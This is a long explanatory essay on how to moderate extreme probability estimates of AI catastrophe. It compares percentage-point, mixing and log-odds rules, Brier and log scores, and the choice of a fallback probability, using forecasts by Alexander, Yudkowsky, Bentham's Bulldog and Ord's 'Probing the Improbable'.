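# Moderating probabilities on linear and log-odds scales for catastrophic risk

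## What does it mean to moderate a probability of catastrophe?

Moderating a probability means moving it towards a less extreme value because the judgment behind it may be overconfident. For example, a weather forecaster moderates her forecast if she first thinks the chance of rain is 95%, remembers how often that feeling has misled her, and announces 85%. The practice matters most where people hold extreme numbers and nobody can check them soon, as with the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence. A catastrophe here means that advanced AI systems kill nearly everyone or permanently take control of the world from humanity. Some people who have thought about this risk for decades put it above 99%, and others put it at one in a million or less. Both groups hear the same advice, which is to be less extreme because people are overconfident.

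How far that advice should move anyone depends on which measure of distance between probabilities they use.

### Probability, odds and log-odds

The numbers in this dispute are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow gives rain a probability of 30%. Similarly, "a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe" describes how strongly someone believes a catastrophe will happen, since the figure can't be calculated from past cases and nobody can run the coming century a thousand times and count the catastrophes.

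The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 80% means odds of 80 to 20, or 4:1, and a probability of 20% means odds of 1:4. Writing *p* for the probability and *o* for the odds:

*o* = *p* / (1 − *p*)  and  *p* = *o* / (1 + *o*)

The log-odds, *L*, are the natural logarithm of the odds:

*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))  and  *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*))

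A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so on the log-odds scale 80% is 1.39, 20% is −1.39, and even odds are zero. The scale has no end in either direction, so complete certainty would be infinitely far from zero.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1:19 | −2.94 |
| 20% | 1:4 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4:1 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 19:1 | 2.94 |

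A change from 50% to 80% is thirty percentage points, while a change from 80% to 95% is only fifteen. In log-odds, however, the second change is slightly larger (1.56 against 1.39). So which of two changes in belief is larger can depend on the scale used.

People use log-odds because evidence multiplies odds, so a given piece of evidence shifts the log-odds by the same amount wherever you start. Suppose you give a 20% chance that a friend is at home, then see a light in her window, which is six times as likely if she is in as if she is out. Your odds go from 1:4 to 6:4, which is 60%. If you had started at 50%, the light would have raised your probability to about 86%. The gains are 40 and about 36 percentage points, but both are 1.79 in log-odds.

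A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. For example, she is calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Overconfidence is one kind of miscalibration, in which stated probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. A quiz player who claims 99% certainty for each of 100 answers and gets 20 wrong is overconfident. An analyst who gives each of 100 events a 1% chance is also overconfident if ten of them happen.

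Calibration is a property of a set of judgments, so a single forecast can't be well or poorly calibrated. Nobody would be left to score forecasts after human extinction. Anyone who tells a forecaster of AI catastrophe to be humbler is therefore relying on a record from other questions and assuming that it carries over to this one.

### Readers who wanted one in a million

In 2015 the Global Priorities Project, a research group, put a calculator online that let visitors estimate how much AI risk should concern them. A drop-down menu offered probabilities from 90% to 0.01% that dangerous superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would arise within a century. Some readers complained that the lowest option was much too high. One of them put the chance of even human-level AI this century at one in a million or less.

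In *On Overconfidence* (2015), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued against claiming one-in-a-million certainty that there will be no superintelligent AI. He cited trivia experiments in which people who claimed that level of certainty were wrong about 5% of the time. To justify it, a person would have to be able to make a million comparable statements and get about one wrong. At 25 statements to the page, these would fill 27 books as long as *War and Peace*. Each would have to be a prediction about the next century of technology, as difficult as the one about AI. Alexander thought that almost nobody could make that many predictions with a single error, especially when so many of them would declare some invention impossible. Ernest Rutherford, for example, dismissed atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to get it.

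His other argument is that forecasters can overlook routes to human-level AI. Suppose there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering produces people far cleverer than anyone who has lived, and a 1% chance that such people could then build human-level AI this century. That route alone contributes one in ten thousand, a hundred times the reader's whole estimate. To keep an estimate of one in a million, the reader must be almost certain that neither this route nor any other will succeed, including routes the reader has never thought of.

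Tiny probabilities can be right, and Alexander did not claim otherwise. A lottery ticket has less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and anyone could fill the 27 volumes with the names of people who won't win. To justify such a low probability, a forecaster needs a model of the process and good reason to trust it, with confidence in the model as strong as the estimate requires. If a model gives a one-in-a-million estimate but has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being the wrong model, the forecaster's overall probability is no longer one in a million, unless the alternative models give an equally low figure.

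The bookshelf argument is persuasive against one in a million but weakens quickly as the probability rises. At 0.01%, the writer needs 10,000 statements with one mistake, which is 400 pages. At 1%, he needs only four pages. Most people would reject the bookshelf and accept the four pages, but somewhere in between, intuition stops being a useful guide. The argument also depends on which statements go in the book. Predictions about technology are correlated, so one false assumption could make thousands of them wrong at once, and a forecaster may have a long clean record and then a very bad decade. Alexander showed that the complaining readers should raise their estimate from one in a million, but his argument doesn't establish how far.

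From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* defends very low probabilities on principle and objects to giving every unprecedented disaster a floor of 1% or 5%. It argues that probabilities in large systems tend toward 0 or 1. For example, the chance that twenty fair coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for forty coins it is less than one in a trillion. The AI researcher Neel Nanda had objected to this line of thought on the grounds that the person reasoning is always a small and fallible system, however large the thing they are reasoning about. From the New World answers that a well-supported historical pattern deserves more trust than this objection allows, and points out that earlier industrial and scientific revolutions all slowed down before they produced anything like superintelligence.

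The coin example doesn't settle much, because we know that the coins are independent and fair, and we know nothing similar about AI development. And if probabilities in large systems tend toward 0 or 1, someone who expects catastrophe can use the same principle to defend 99.9%. The choice between 0 and 1 therefore depends entirely on the historical pattern, and a reasonable person could be wrong about that kind of evidence more than once in a million times.

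### Authors who are nearly certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the other end. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." They say they do not mean this as hyperbole.

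That sentence is conditional and gives no number. The New York Times profile *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) opens with Yudkowsky telling the reporter that there was a 99.5% chance that AI was going to kill him. The two claims differ slightly, because a person could be nearly sure of the conditional and still hope that governments will stop anyone from building the AI in question.

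Reviewers asked for more humility. Kraus (2025) made the complaint in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The investor's blog post *If Anyone Builds It* (2025) called the book overconfident and told readers to remember the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's First Law, which says that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Alexander had used the same rule ten years earlier against people who thought AI was impossible. The rule applies to both views, because claiming that superintelligence built by present methods will certainly kill everyone amounts to claiming that survival is impossible.

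The fullest exchange began when a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for their near-certainty. He put his own probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) at 2.6%. He wrote that there is reason to distrust extreme confidence in either direction because the future is hard to predict. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that this objection also applies to the blogger's estimate, which makes him more than 97% sure that the catastrophe will not happen. Harms thought the blogger's own reasoning should bring him closer to the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimate is about 10%.

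How Bentham's Bulldog reached 2.6% bears directly on what moderation means. He listed five ways to escape and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

- nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%)
- ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%)
- better alignment methods succeed where ordinary training failed (70%)
- alarming near-misses lead people to shut the systems down (60%)
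- the systems turn out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%)

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, even though none of the five inputs is extreme. Harms called this an instance of what Yudkowsky had named the multiple stage fallacy. People give each stage a middling probability because that feels modest, and with enough stages they can drive any product towards zero. Estimates that feel modest can also produce a high probability of catastrophe. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which feels cautious enough, the chance of humanity dying at some point in the century is 63%.

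Bentham's Bulldog knew of the fallacy and denied committing it, because he had conditioned each stage on the failure of the ones before. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. Whether these five are accurate is a question about AI, and no one can settle it by applying a rule of modesty. The example shows that a person can assign a moderate probability to every part of an argument and still reach an extreme final probability, so "be less extreme" is incomplete advice until someone says which number it applies to. From here on, it applies to the final probability of catastrophe.

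Harms also thought the charge of overconfidence was misplaced. The book makes a claim about the world, that everyone will die, but doesn't claim that its readers should believe this with more than 90% probability. He would think it a mistake for a non-expert to finish one short book as pessimistic as its authors, who became so after years of looking for solutions and failing to find any. This is a fair defence of the book as an argument, but it doesn't answer the charge against the 99.5%, because years of private effort are the kind of evidence that can make a person more confident than he should be.

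### What counts as the same correction

The two extremes don't cancel out, as Alexander saw. He proposed, half in jest, a theorem that two rational people should not both end up 99.9% confident on opposite sides of a question, since each should worry about how an equally capable mind reached the opposite view. In a survey of about 1,400 readers of the website LessWrong, roughly 80 were at least 99.9% sure that our galaxy contains other intelligent life, and roughly 170 were at least 99.9% sure that it doesn't. One of these groups must be badly wrong, though nobody yet knows which. At least one camp in the AI dispute is also far wrong, and fairness seems to require the same correction for both, regardless of which one we favor.

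Harms asked Bentham's Bulldog to move from 2.6% to about 10%, which adds a little over seven percentage points and multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about four. An equal reduction to Yudkowsky's 99.5% could be measured in percentage points or in odds, and either could be called even-handed. Subtracting seven points brings him down to about 92%, which leaves humanity roughly an 8% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Dividing the odds by four brings him down only to about 98%, which leaves a 2% chance.

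Writers often choose a scale without saying so. Alexander measured overconfidence in ratios. He derived a chance of AI catastrophe of about 4% from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2014 survey of highly cited AI researchers, and told readers who preferred one in a million that they were 40,000 times as confident as the experts. The same readers differ from the experts by about four percentage points, which hardly sounds like a disagreement.

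A probability is extreme only by comparison with some other number. People often mean that it is far from 50%. But a man who gives his lottery ticket a 40% chance of winning is close to 50% and wildly overconfident, and he should give a much lower number. The value towards which a correction moves a probability is its anchor. Advice to "be humbler" is incomplete without one, because the anchor can decide even the direction of the move. Bentham's Bulldog should raise his estimate of 2.6% if the anchor is 50%, but lower it if the anchor is the record of past predictions of human extinction, all of which have failed so far.

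Two moves will serve as running examples. Someone who is 99% sure of an AI catastrophe accepts the advice and lowers their estimate to 90%. Someone else, who starts at 0.01%, the lowest figure on the 2015 calculator, also accepts it and moves up to 1%. The first person moves further in percentage points, but the second changes their odds by a larger factor. Any requirement that both sides make the same correction must therefore specify how to measure it.

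## How large are the moves from 99% to 90% and from 0.01% to 1%?

The table gives the size of each move on four measures.

| Measure of size | 99% to 90% | 0.01% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 9 | 0.99 |
| Factor in odds | 11 | 101 |
| Log-odds | 2.40 | 4.62 |
| Bits of evidence | 3.5 | 6.7 |

The move from 99% to 90% is about nine times as large as the move from 0.01% to 1% in percentage points, but about half as large in log-odds. Log-odds can be measured in bits, and a change of one bit doubles or halves the odds.

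Alexander got his figure of 40,000 by dividing one probability by the other, which is less reliable because the result depends on which outcome you name. Moving from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the probability of catastrophe by 100, but it lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe only from 99.99% to 99%. Odds avoid this problem because the same move raises the odds of catastrophe and lowers the odds of avoiding it by the same factor, 101.

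### Rules that take 99% to 90%

Several rules for moderating probabilities take 99% to 90% but move 0.01% to different values, so the change from 99% to 90% doesn't show which rule was used. Similarly, a shop that cuts the price of a coat from $100 to $90 could be taking either $10 or 10% off everything. The new price of a $20 shirt would show which, because it would be $10 under the first policy and $18 under the second.

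A log-odds shift multiplies or divides the odds by a fixed factor, *f*. To move every forecast towards the middle, it has to divide the odds above 50% and multiply them below:

*o*′ = *o* / *f* above 50%  and  *o*′ = *f* × *o* below 50%

Moving from 99% to 90% divides the odds by 11, from 99:1 to 9:1. Multiplying the odds of 0.01% by 11 takes them from 1:9,999 to 11:9,999, a probability of 0.11%.

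Log-odds scaling shrinks the distance from an anchor by a constant proportion. If *A* is the log-odds of the anchor and *k* is the fraction of the distance that remains:

*L*′ = *A* + *k*(*L* − *A*)

With an anchor of 50%, *A* is zero, so the new log-odds are *k* times the old ones. Moving from 99% to 90% reduces the log-odds from 4.60 to 2.20, so *k* is 0.478. Multiplying the log-odds of 0.01%, which are −9.21, by the same *k* gives −4.40, or a probability of about 1.2%.

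Mixing takes a weighted average of the stated probability and the anchor, *a*, with weight *w* on the anchor:

*p*′ = (1 − *w*)*p* + *wa*

Giving a 50% anchor a weight of 18.4% brings 99% down to 90%. The same weight brings 0.01% up to 9.2%, almost all of which comes from the anchor, since 18.4% of 50% is 9.2%. A starting probability of one in a million would therefore end up at about the same figure.

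The simplest rule, moving everyone by the same number of percentage points, can't work in general because the probability scale has ends. A nine-point move takes 99% to 90% and 0.01% to 9.01%, but someone at 95% who learns she has been too cautious can't add nine points, and someone at 5% who learns he expects too many disasters can't subtract nine. Moving everyone towards the middle avoids impossible numbers, but it can reverse the order of two people's estimates. Someone at 51% would drop to 42% and someone at 49% would rise to 58%, so the person who had thought catastrophe more likely would now think it less likely than the other does.

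The log-odds scale has no ends, so a log-odds shift never produces an impossible probability. Like a linear shift, however, it can overshoot 50% when the starting probability is near the middle. Dividing the odds by 11 takes 70% to 17.5%, which is farther from 50% than 70% is. Stopping the shift at 50% would prevent this, but every probability between 8.3% and 91.7% would then become exactly 50%.

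This trouble arises because the shift changes direction at 50%. Statisticians normally use a shift that doesn't. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, combine shifting and scaling in a single formula, which in odds is:

*o*′ = *δo*^*γ*

They tried it on forecasts of whether the home team would win ice hockey games. The shift, *δ*, brings the average forecast into line with how often home teams win. The scaling exponent, *γ*, spreads the forecasts out or draws them together. A *δ* of 1/11 would take 99% to 90%, but also 0.01% down to 0.0009%. This suits a forecaster who expects too many catastrophes, but not the advice to be humbler, which is meant for people who are too sure in either direction.

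Scaling with *k* above 1 makes forecasts more extreme. Machine-learning researchers know the combined formula as Platt scaling, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, shows that a common method of sharpening group forecasts is the same formula without the shift. Sharpening helps only if the original forecasts were too close to 50%. In a test in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), multiplying the log-odds of AI forecasts by √3, which takes 90% to about 98%, raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 0 or 1), so higher is worse. Choosing between shrinking and stretching forecasts requires a record of outcomes.

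### What each rule asks of the other side

Suppose instead that someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely concedes first, agreeing to go from 0.01% to 1%, and asks the person at 99% to accept the same correction. The last column of the table shows the result under each rule when his move, rather than hers, sets the size of the correction.

| Rule | If 99% becomes 90%, 0.01% becomes | If 0.01% becomes 1%, 99% becomes |
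|---|---|---|
| Log-odds shift | 0.11% | 49.5% |
| Log-odds scaling towards 50% | 1.2% | 90.8% |
| Mixing with 50% | 9.2% | 98.0% |
| Fixed shift in percentage points | 9.01% | 98.01% |

On a log-odds scale, raising a probability from 0.01% to 1% is as large a move as lowering one from 99% to 49.5%. The first move multiplies the odds by 101, and dividing odds of 99:1 by 101 leaves slightly less than even odds. The person who moved to 1% still thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, while the person who moved to 49.5% has gone from near-certainty to thinking it about as likely as not. Few people would call these equal concessions, although they are the same size in log-odds.

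Under log-odds scaling, by contrast, the two moves are nearly the same correction, because halving the log-odds takes 99% to 90.9% and 0.01% to 0.99%. Halving the log-odds means taking the square root of the odds. The square roots of 99 and 9,999 are about 9.95 and 100, so the new odds are about 10:1 and 1:100. The second move is about twice as long in log-odds because 0.01% starts about twice as far from 50% as 99% does, and the rule shrinks both distances by the same proportion.

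Someone who complains that the move to 1% is far too large, given that the other side went only to 90%, may therefore be assuming a log-odds shift without having argued for one, while someone who thinks it far too small may be assuming a mixture. Without a reason to prefer one rule, the two moves don't show that either side moved too little.

The choice between linear and log-odds moderation matters much less in the middle of the scale. Scaling is a weighted average taken in log-odds instead of probabilities. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares ways of combining two forecasts. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, the ordinary average is 55% and the log-odds average is 57%. For 0.01% and 50%, the ordinary average is 25% and the log-odds average is 0.99%. Ordinary averaging that works well for elections or football can therefore go badly wrong for remote catastrophes,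 and people wouldn't discover this from everyday forecasts.

Tammet and colleagues also derive conditions under which each method is exactly right. A weighted average is right if one of several accounts of a situation is true and each account is weighted by its probability. Dividing the log-odds by a constant is right if the forecaster has exaggerated them by that factor. Which method suits a person with an extreme view about AI depends on what has gone wrong with their judgment.

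The anchor matters as much as the rule. If the anchor is 1% instead of 50%, and each rule is again set to take 99% to 90%, scaling takes 0.01% to 0.03% instead of 1.2%, and mixing takes it to 0.10% instead of 9.2%. Mixing then gives slightly less than the log-odds shift did. The large correction in the table came mostly from treating 50% as the sensible default for catastrophe when in doubt, and someone who rejects that default has no reason to accept 9.2%.

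### Why log-odds measure evidence

The best argument for log-odds is that evidence multiplies odds, as the light in the friend's window did. This is Bayes' rule, and the multiplier, which was six for the light, is called the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(likelihood ratio)

In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good calls the last term the weight of evidence. One of his examples is a die that is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as likely from the loaded die, so each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, which is one bit of evidence. Someone who starts at 0.01% needs seven sixes in a row to get past 1%, while someone who starts at 90% needs four to get past 99%. By this measure, the gap between 0.01% and 1% is about twice as large as the gap between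 90% and 99%.

Alan Turing was already using these factors at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, where Good worked as a codebreaker. They measured weight of evidence in decibans and thought that one deciban was about the smallest amount a person could notice. Ten decibans change the odds by a factor of ten, so the move from 99% to 90% is about 10 decibans and the move from 0.01% to 1% is about 20. *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (Good, 1950) called the logarithm of the odds "plausibility", but it is now usually called log-odds.

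Percentage points do not measure the strength of evidence, as Good shows with three rises of 25 points: from 50% to 75%, from 75% to 100%, and from 90% to 115%. The first needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only three. The second needs infinitely strong evidence, because no finite ratio can turn odds of 3:1 into certainty. The third is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

Some of the enthusiasm for log-odds rests on the weaker argument that they match how differences feel. In *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (1995) admitted that the difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 meant little to him, whereas the difference between 30 and 40 decibels of evidence (the same unit as Good's decibans) had a clear meaning. He appealed to the Weber–Fechner law, which says that people perceive ratios of sound or brightness more readily than absolute differences.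 Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online reference entry, makes the same appeal, noting that going from 1% to one in a million feels like a much bigger jump than going from 11% to 10%, even though both are about one percentage point. The first is a change of 13.3 bits and the second about 0.15 bits.

Most people would share that feeling, but it doesn't show how much anyone should moderate a forecast, because the advice to be humbler is meant to correct people's feelings about probabilities. The argument from Bayes' rule is much better, because it doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the numbers.

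Someone who moderates a forecast about AI has usually decided that she weighed the old evidence badly, not learned anything new. Log-odds measure how much evidence would justify the gap between her old view and her new one, but they don't show what kind of mistake she made. If she started from 50% and counted every piece of evidence twice, her log-odds are double what they should be, and halving them is the right correction. If she relied on a theory that may be worthless, she needs a different correction. Someone who fully accepts Bayes' rule can make either mistake.

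### Why log-odds don't settle how bad an error is

By the usual ways of scoring forecasts, a person who says 99% when they should say 90% makes a worse error than one who says 0.01% when they should say 1%, even though the second person is further off in log-odds.

Suppose that things people call 99% likely happen 90% of the time, and that things they call 0.01% likely happen 1% of the time. With the Brier score, the average penalty for overconfidence is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the true frequency. That is 0.0081 in the first case and 0.000098 in the second, so the first penalty is about 83 times as large.

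The log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, also penalizes the error at 99% more. The average penalty for overconfidence is 0.144 for saying 99% when the right probability is 90%, and 0.036 for saying 0.01% when it is 1%, so the first error is about four times as bad by this measure. Someone who says 0.01% gets a large penalty when the event happens, but that is only one time in a hundred, and the other ninety-nine times they score slightly better than someone who said 1%. So log-odds distance and the log score are different measures, although both use logarithms.

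The Brier score and the log score differ because they give different weights to decisions. A farmer who can protect a $10,000 crop from frost for $500 should pay if the chance of frost is above 5%. An error in the forecast costs her money only if the forecast and the true chance fall on opposite sides of 5%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains how both scores add up losses over decisions like hers, each with its own threshold. The Brier score spreads the thresholds evenly over percentage points, while the log score spreads them evenly over log-odds, which gives far more weight to decisions with very low or very high thresholds.

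If the farmer believes 99% when the truth is 90%, she may pay up to $9,900 for protection worth $9,000 and lose up to $900. If she believes 0.01% when the truth is 1%, she may turn down protection worth $100 that costs little more than $1, and lose up to $99. The log score puts about twice as many decisions between 0.01% and 1% as between 90% and 99%, because the gap is about twice as wide in log-odds. But the worst mistake in the lower range costs only about a ninth as much, so believing 99% when the truth is 90% is still the worse error overall.

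McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* makes a principled case for the log score. It builds on an old theorem that, of the scores that reward honest forecasts, the log score is the only one that depends solely on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This property is attractive when a question has many possible answers, because probabilities given to things that didn't happen seem irrelevant. But a question about whether a catastrophe happens has only two answers, and the probability given to one fixes the probability given to the other, so the Brier score has the property too. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer the log score here, and even if it were, the log score would still rank the error at 99% as the worse one.

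Neither score determines how much a move matters in practice, because the probabilities at which real decisions change aren't evenly spread over any scale. Suppose a precaution costs 0.5% of the loss it would prevent. Moving from 0.01% to 1% makes it worth taking, while moving from 99% to 90% leaves it worth taking. If it costs 95% of the loss, only the move from 99% to 90% changes the decision. Good noted that the right action depends on utilities (how good or bad the outcomes are) as well as on the evidence.

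One reader of Arbital objected to its logarithmic scale for a similar reason. Going from a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁹⁹ takes about as much evidence as going from 1% to 10%, but it would be strange to care about the two changes equally. Someone whose probability of a house fire rose from 1% to 10% would buy a smoke alarm, but they would be right to do nothing if it rose from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁹⁹.

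## Which kinds of doubt justify which correction?

Someone who distrusts their own probability of an AI catastrophe may have a broken argument, may have counted the same evidence more than once, or may have noisy judgment, meaning judgment prone to random error. Each problem needs a different correction. Similarly, a shopkeeper who distrusts the total in her accounts may have used the wrong formula, entered some invoices twice, or misread a few figures, and taking 10% off the total would fix none of these errors.

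### The argument may be broken

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. An overall probability also has to cover the case where the argument contains a serious mistake. Writing X for the catastrophe, and a bar for "given that":

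P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | broken) × P(broken)

This is the law of total probability. The catastrophe can happen with the argument sound or with it broken, so adding the probabilities of these two cases gives the total. The formula is also the mixing rule, where the stated probability is P(X | sound), the anchor is P(X | broken), and the weight on the anchor is the chance that the argument is broken.

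In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They assume a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the catastrophe happens. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be by far the most likely explanation.

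Now take the two people who started at 0.01% and 99%. Suppose each admits a 2% chance that their argument is broken, and each would fall back on 50% if it were:

0.98 × 0.01% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.01%

0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 50% = 98.02%

The same doubt multiplies the odds of the person at 0.01% by about 102 but only halves the odds of the person at 99%. The second change is smaller because the person at 99% has already allowed a 1% chance of survival, and the new doubt adds only about one more point. The rule is symmetric around 50%, so someone at 99.99% would drop to 98.99%, which divides their odds by about 102.

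How likely is a serious mistake? Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got the scrutiny that the leading ones get. That is a minimum, because many flawed papers survive. They also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, all of which have to hold:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

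Lord Kelvin used the Earth's loss of heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory failed because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay warms the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, which the United States tested in 1954, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Arguments about superintelligence rest on theory that nobody has tested against an actual superintelligence, so a 2% chance of a serious mistake is probably too low for the arguments on either side.

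Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. An influential analysis put one such risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, in New York, below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere is about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated limit. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although no one would have been alive to observe the alternative. When they repaired the argument, the upper limit on the risk fell to one in a trillion per year.

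A flaw in an argument for safety isn't itself a sign of danger, because its importance depends on how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument failed. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from running the machine. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety case was flawed, staying under that limit would require the probability of disaster, given a flawed case, to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument.

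The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of that collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). At that level the exact number hardly matters, because the reasoning is far more likely to contain a mistake. A separate argument for safety helps more than an even smaller estimate from the same argument. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. People who are confident about AI in either direction should therefore check whether their arguments share an assumption.

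Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument should push a low risk estimate up, even though a broken argument could also have overstated the risk. An estimate near zero has almost no room below it, so nearly any fallback, meaning the estimate we would use if the argument failed, is higher. For the same reason, doubt pulls an estimate near 100% down. Doubt doesn't raise a low estimate when the fallback is just as low. For example, a man who holds one of 10,000 raffle tickets gives himself a 0.01% chance of winning. If he has misunderstood how the raffle works, he still has no reason to think the mistake favors him.

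### Why should the fallback be 50%?

Nearly all of the 1.01% comes from the 50% fallback in the example. The next table shows the results for other fallback values. The second and third columns assume a 2% chance that the argument is broken. The last two columns show how likely a broken argument would have to be to justify each of the running moves.

| Fallback | 0.01% becomes | 99% becomes | Doubt needed for 0.01% to 1% | Doubt needed for 99% to 90% |
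|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.01% | 98.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| 10% | 0.21% | 97.2% | 9.9% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 97.0% | 100% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.012% | 97.0% | impossible | 9.1% |

A 2% doubt can lower the 99% estimate by at most about two percentage points, whatever the fallback. For the person at 0.01%, the fallback determines how far doubt can raise his estimate. If it is 0.1%, as in Ord and colleagues' example, no amount of doubt about his argument can bring him to 1%.

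One person might move from 99% to 90%, and another from 0.01% to 1%. Assuming a 10% chance that the argument is broken, and a fallback probability of 10% if it is, produces both moves almost exactly. Halving the log-odds also comes close. So we couldn't tell from these moves alone which kind of mistake they thought they had made.

The usual case for 50% is that it expresses ignorance. Alexander makes this case in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that we should go ahead with it. Alexander wrote that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. His example was "are bloxors greeblic?", which nobody has any reason to answer either way. He argued that anyone who gives another number is relying on more than uncertainty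 and has to argue for it. His own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 33%.

But "AI kills nearly everyone" is a meaningful claim, unlike a nonsense sentence, and what we know about people, machines and past disasters still bears on it when one argument fails. The 50% also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Catastrophe gets half if we list only catastrophe and no catastrophe, but two-thirds if we list extinction, permanent loss of control and continued human rule and treat them equally. Alexander himself says that if a huge alien ship were approaching Earth, we couldn't list a hundred things the aliens might do and conclude that the chance of their killing us was 1%. His objection to assigning equal chances in this way also applies to a list of two.

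No historical base rate is an obvious replacement. Alexander notes that one could count about a hundred major inventions since agriculture began, none of which killed humanity, and get a base rate near 0%. One could also count about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one, and get a base rate near 100% because the earlier species always died out. People who disagree about AI will disagree about which list it belongs on, so they will have the same dispute over which fallback to use.

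In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues for very low starting probabilities. He criticizes the view that the risk of human extinction is high this century, will soon fall at least ten-thousandfold, and will stay low for perhaps a million years. He argues that countless other detailed stories about the future compete with this one, and they can't all be true, so most must have tiny probabilities. He would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. He thinks a claim needs substantial evidence before anyone gives it even a 1% probability. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that, before the argument begins, people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible, and that neither side can treat its own starting point as the default.

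Thorstad's argument works best against detailed stories. "AI kills nearly everyone or permanently takes control" covers many stories, which may add up to a substantial probability even if each is tiny. The same is true of "humanity stays in charge", however, so this doesn't justify returning to 50% either. Under the mixing rule, even people who distrust every particular story about AI catastrophe can coherently hold the floor of a few percent that From the New World rejects, because it can come entirely from their fallback. But they still have to explain why their fallback isn't 0.01%.

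A better way to choose the fallback is to imagine learning that your main argument has failed while you keep everything else you know. Suppose the person whose estimate is 0.01% relies on an argument that nobody can build superintelligence this century. Without it, he might adopt about the 4% that Alexander derived from the 2014 survey of AI researchers. With that fallback, a 2% doubt about the argument would raise his estimate to about 0.09%, and a doubt of about 25% would raise it to 1%. That much doubt doesn't seem excessive for a single argument about the next century of technology. So he may well have good reason to move to 1%, but not because 50% is the default for anything uncertain.

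### The evidence may count for less than it seemed

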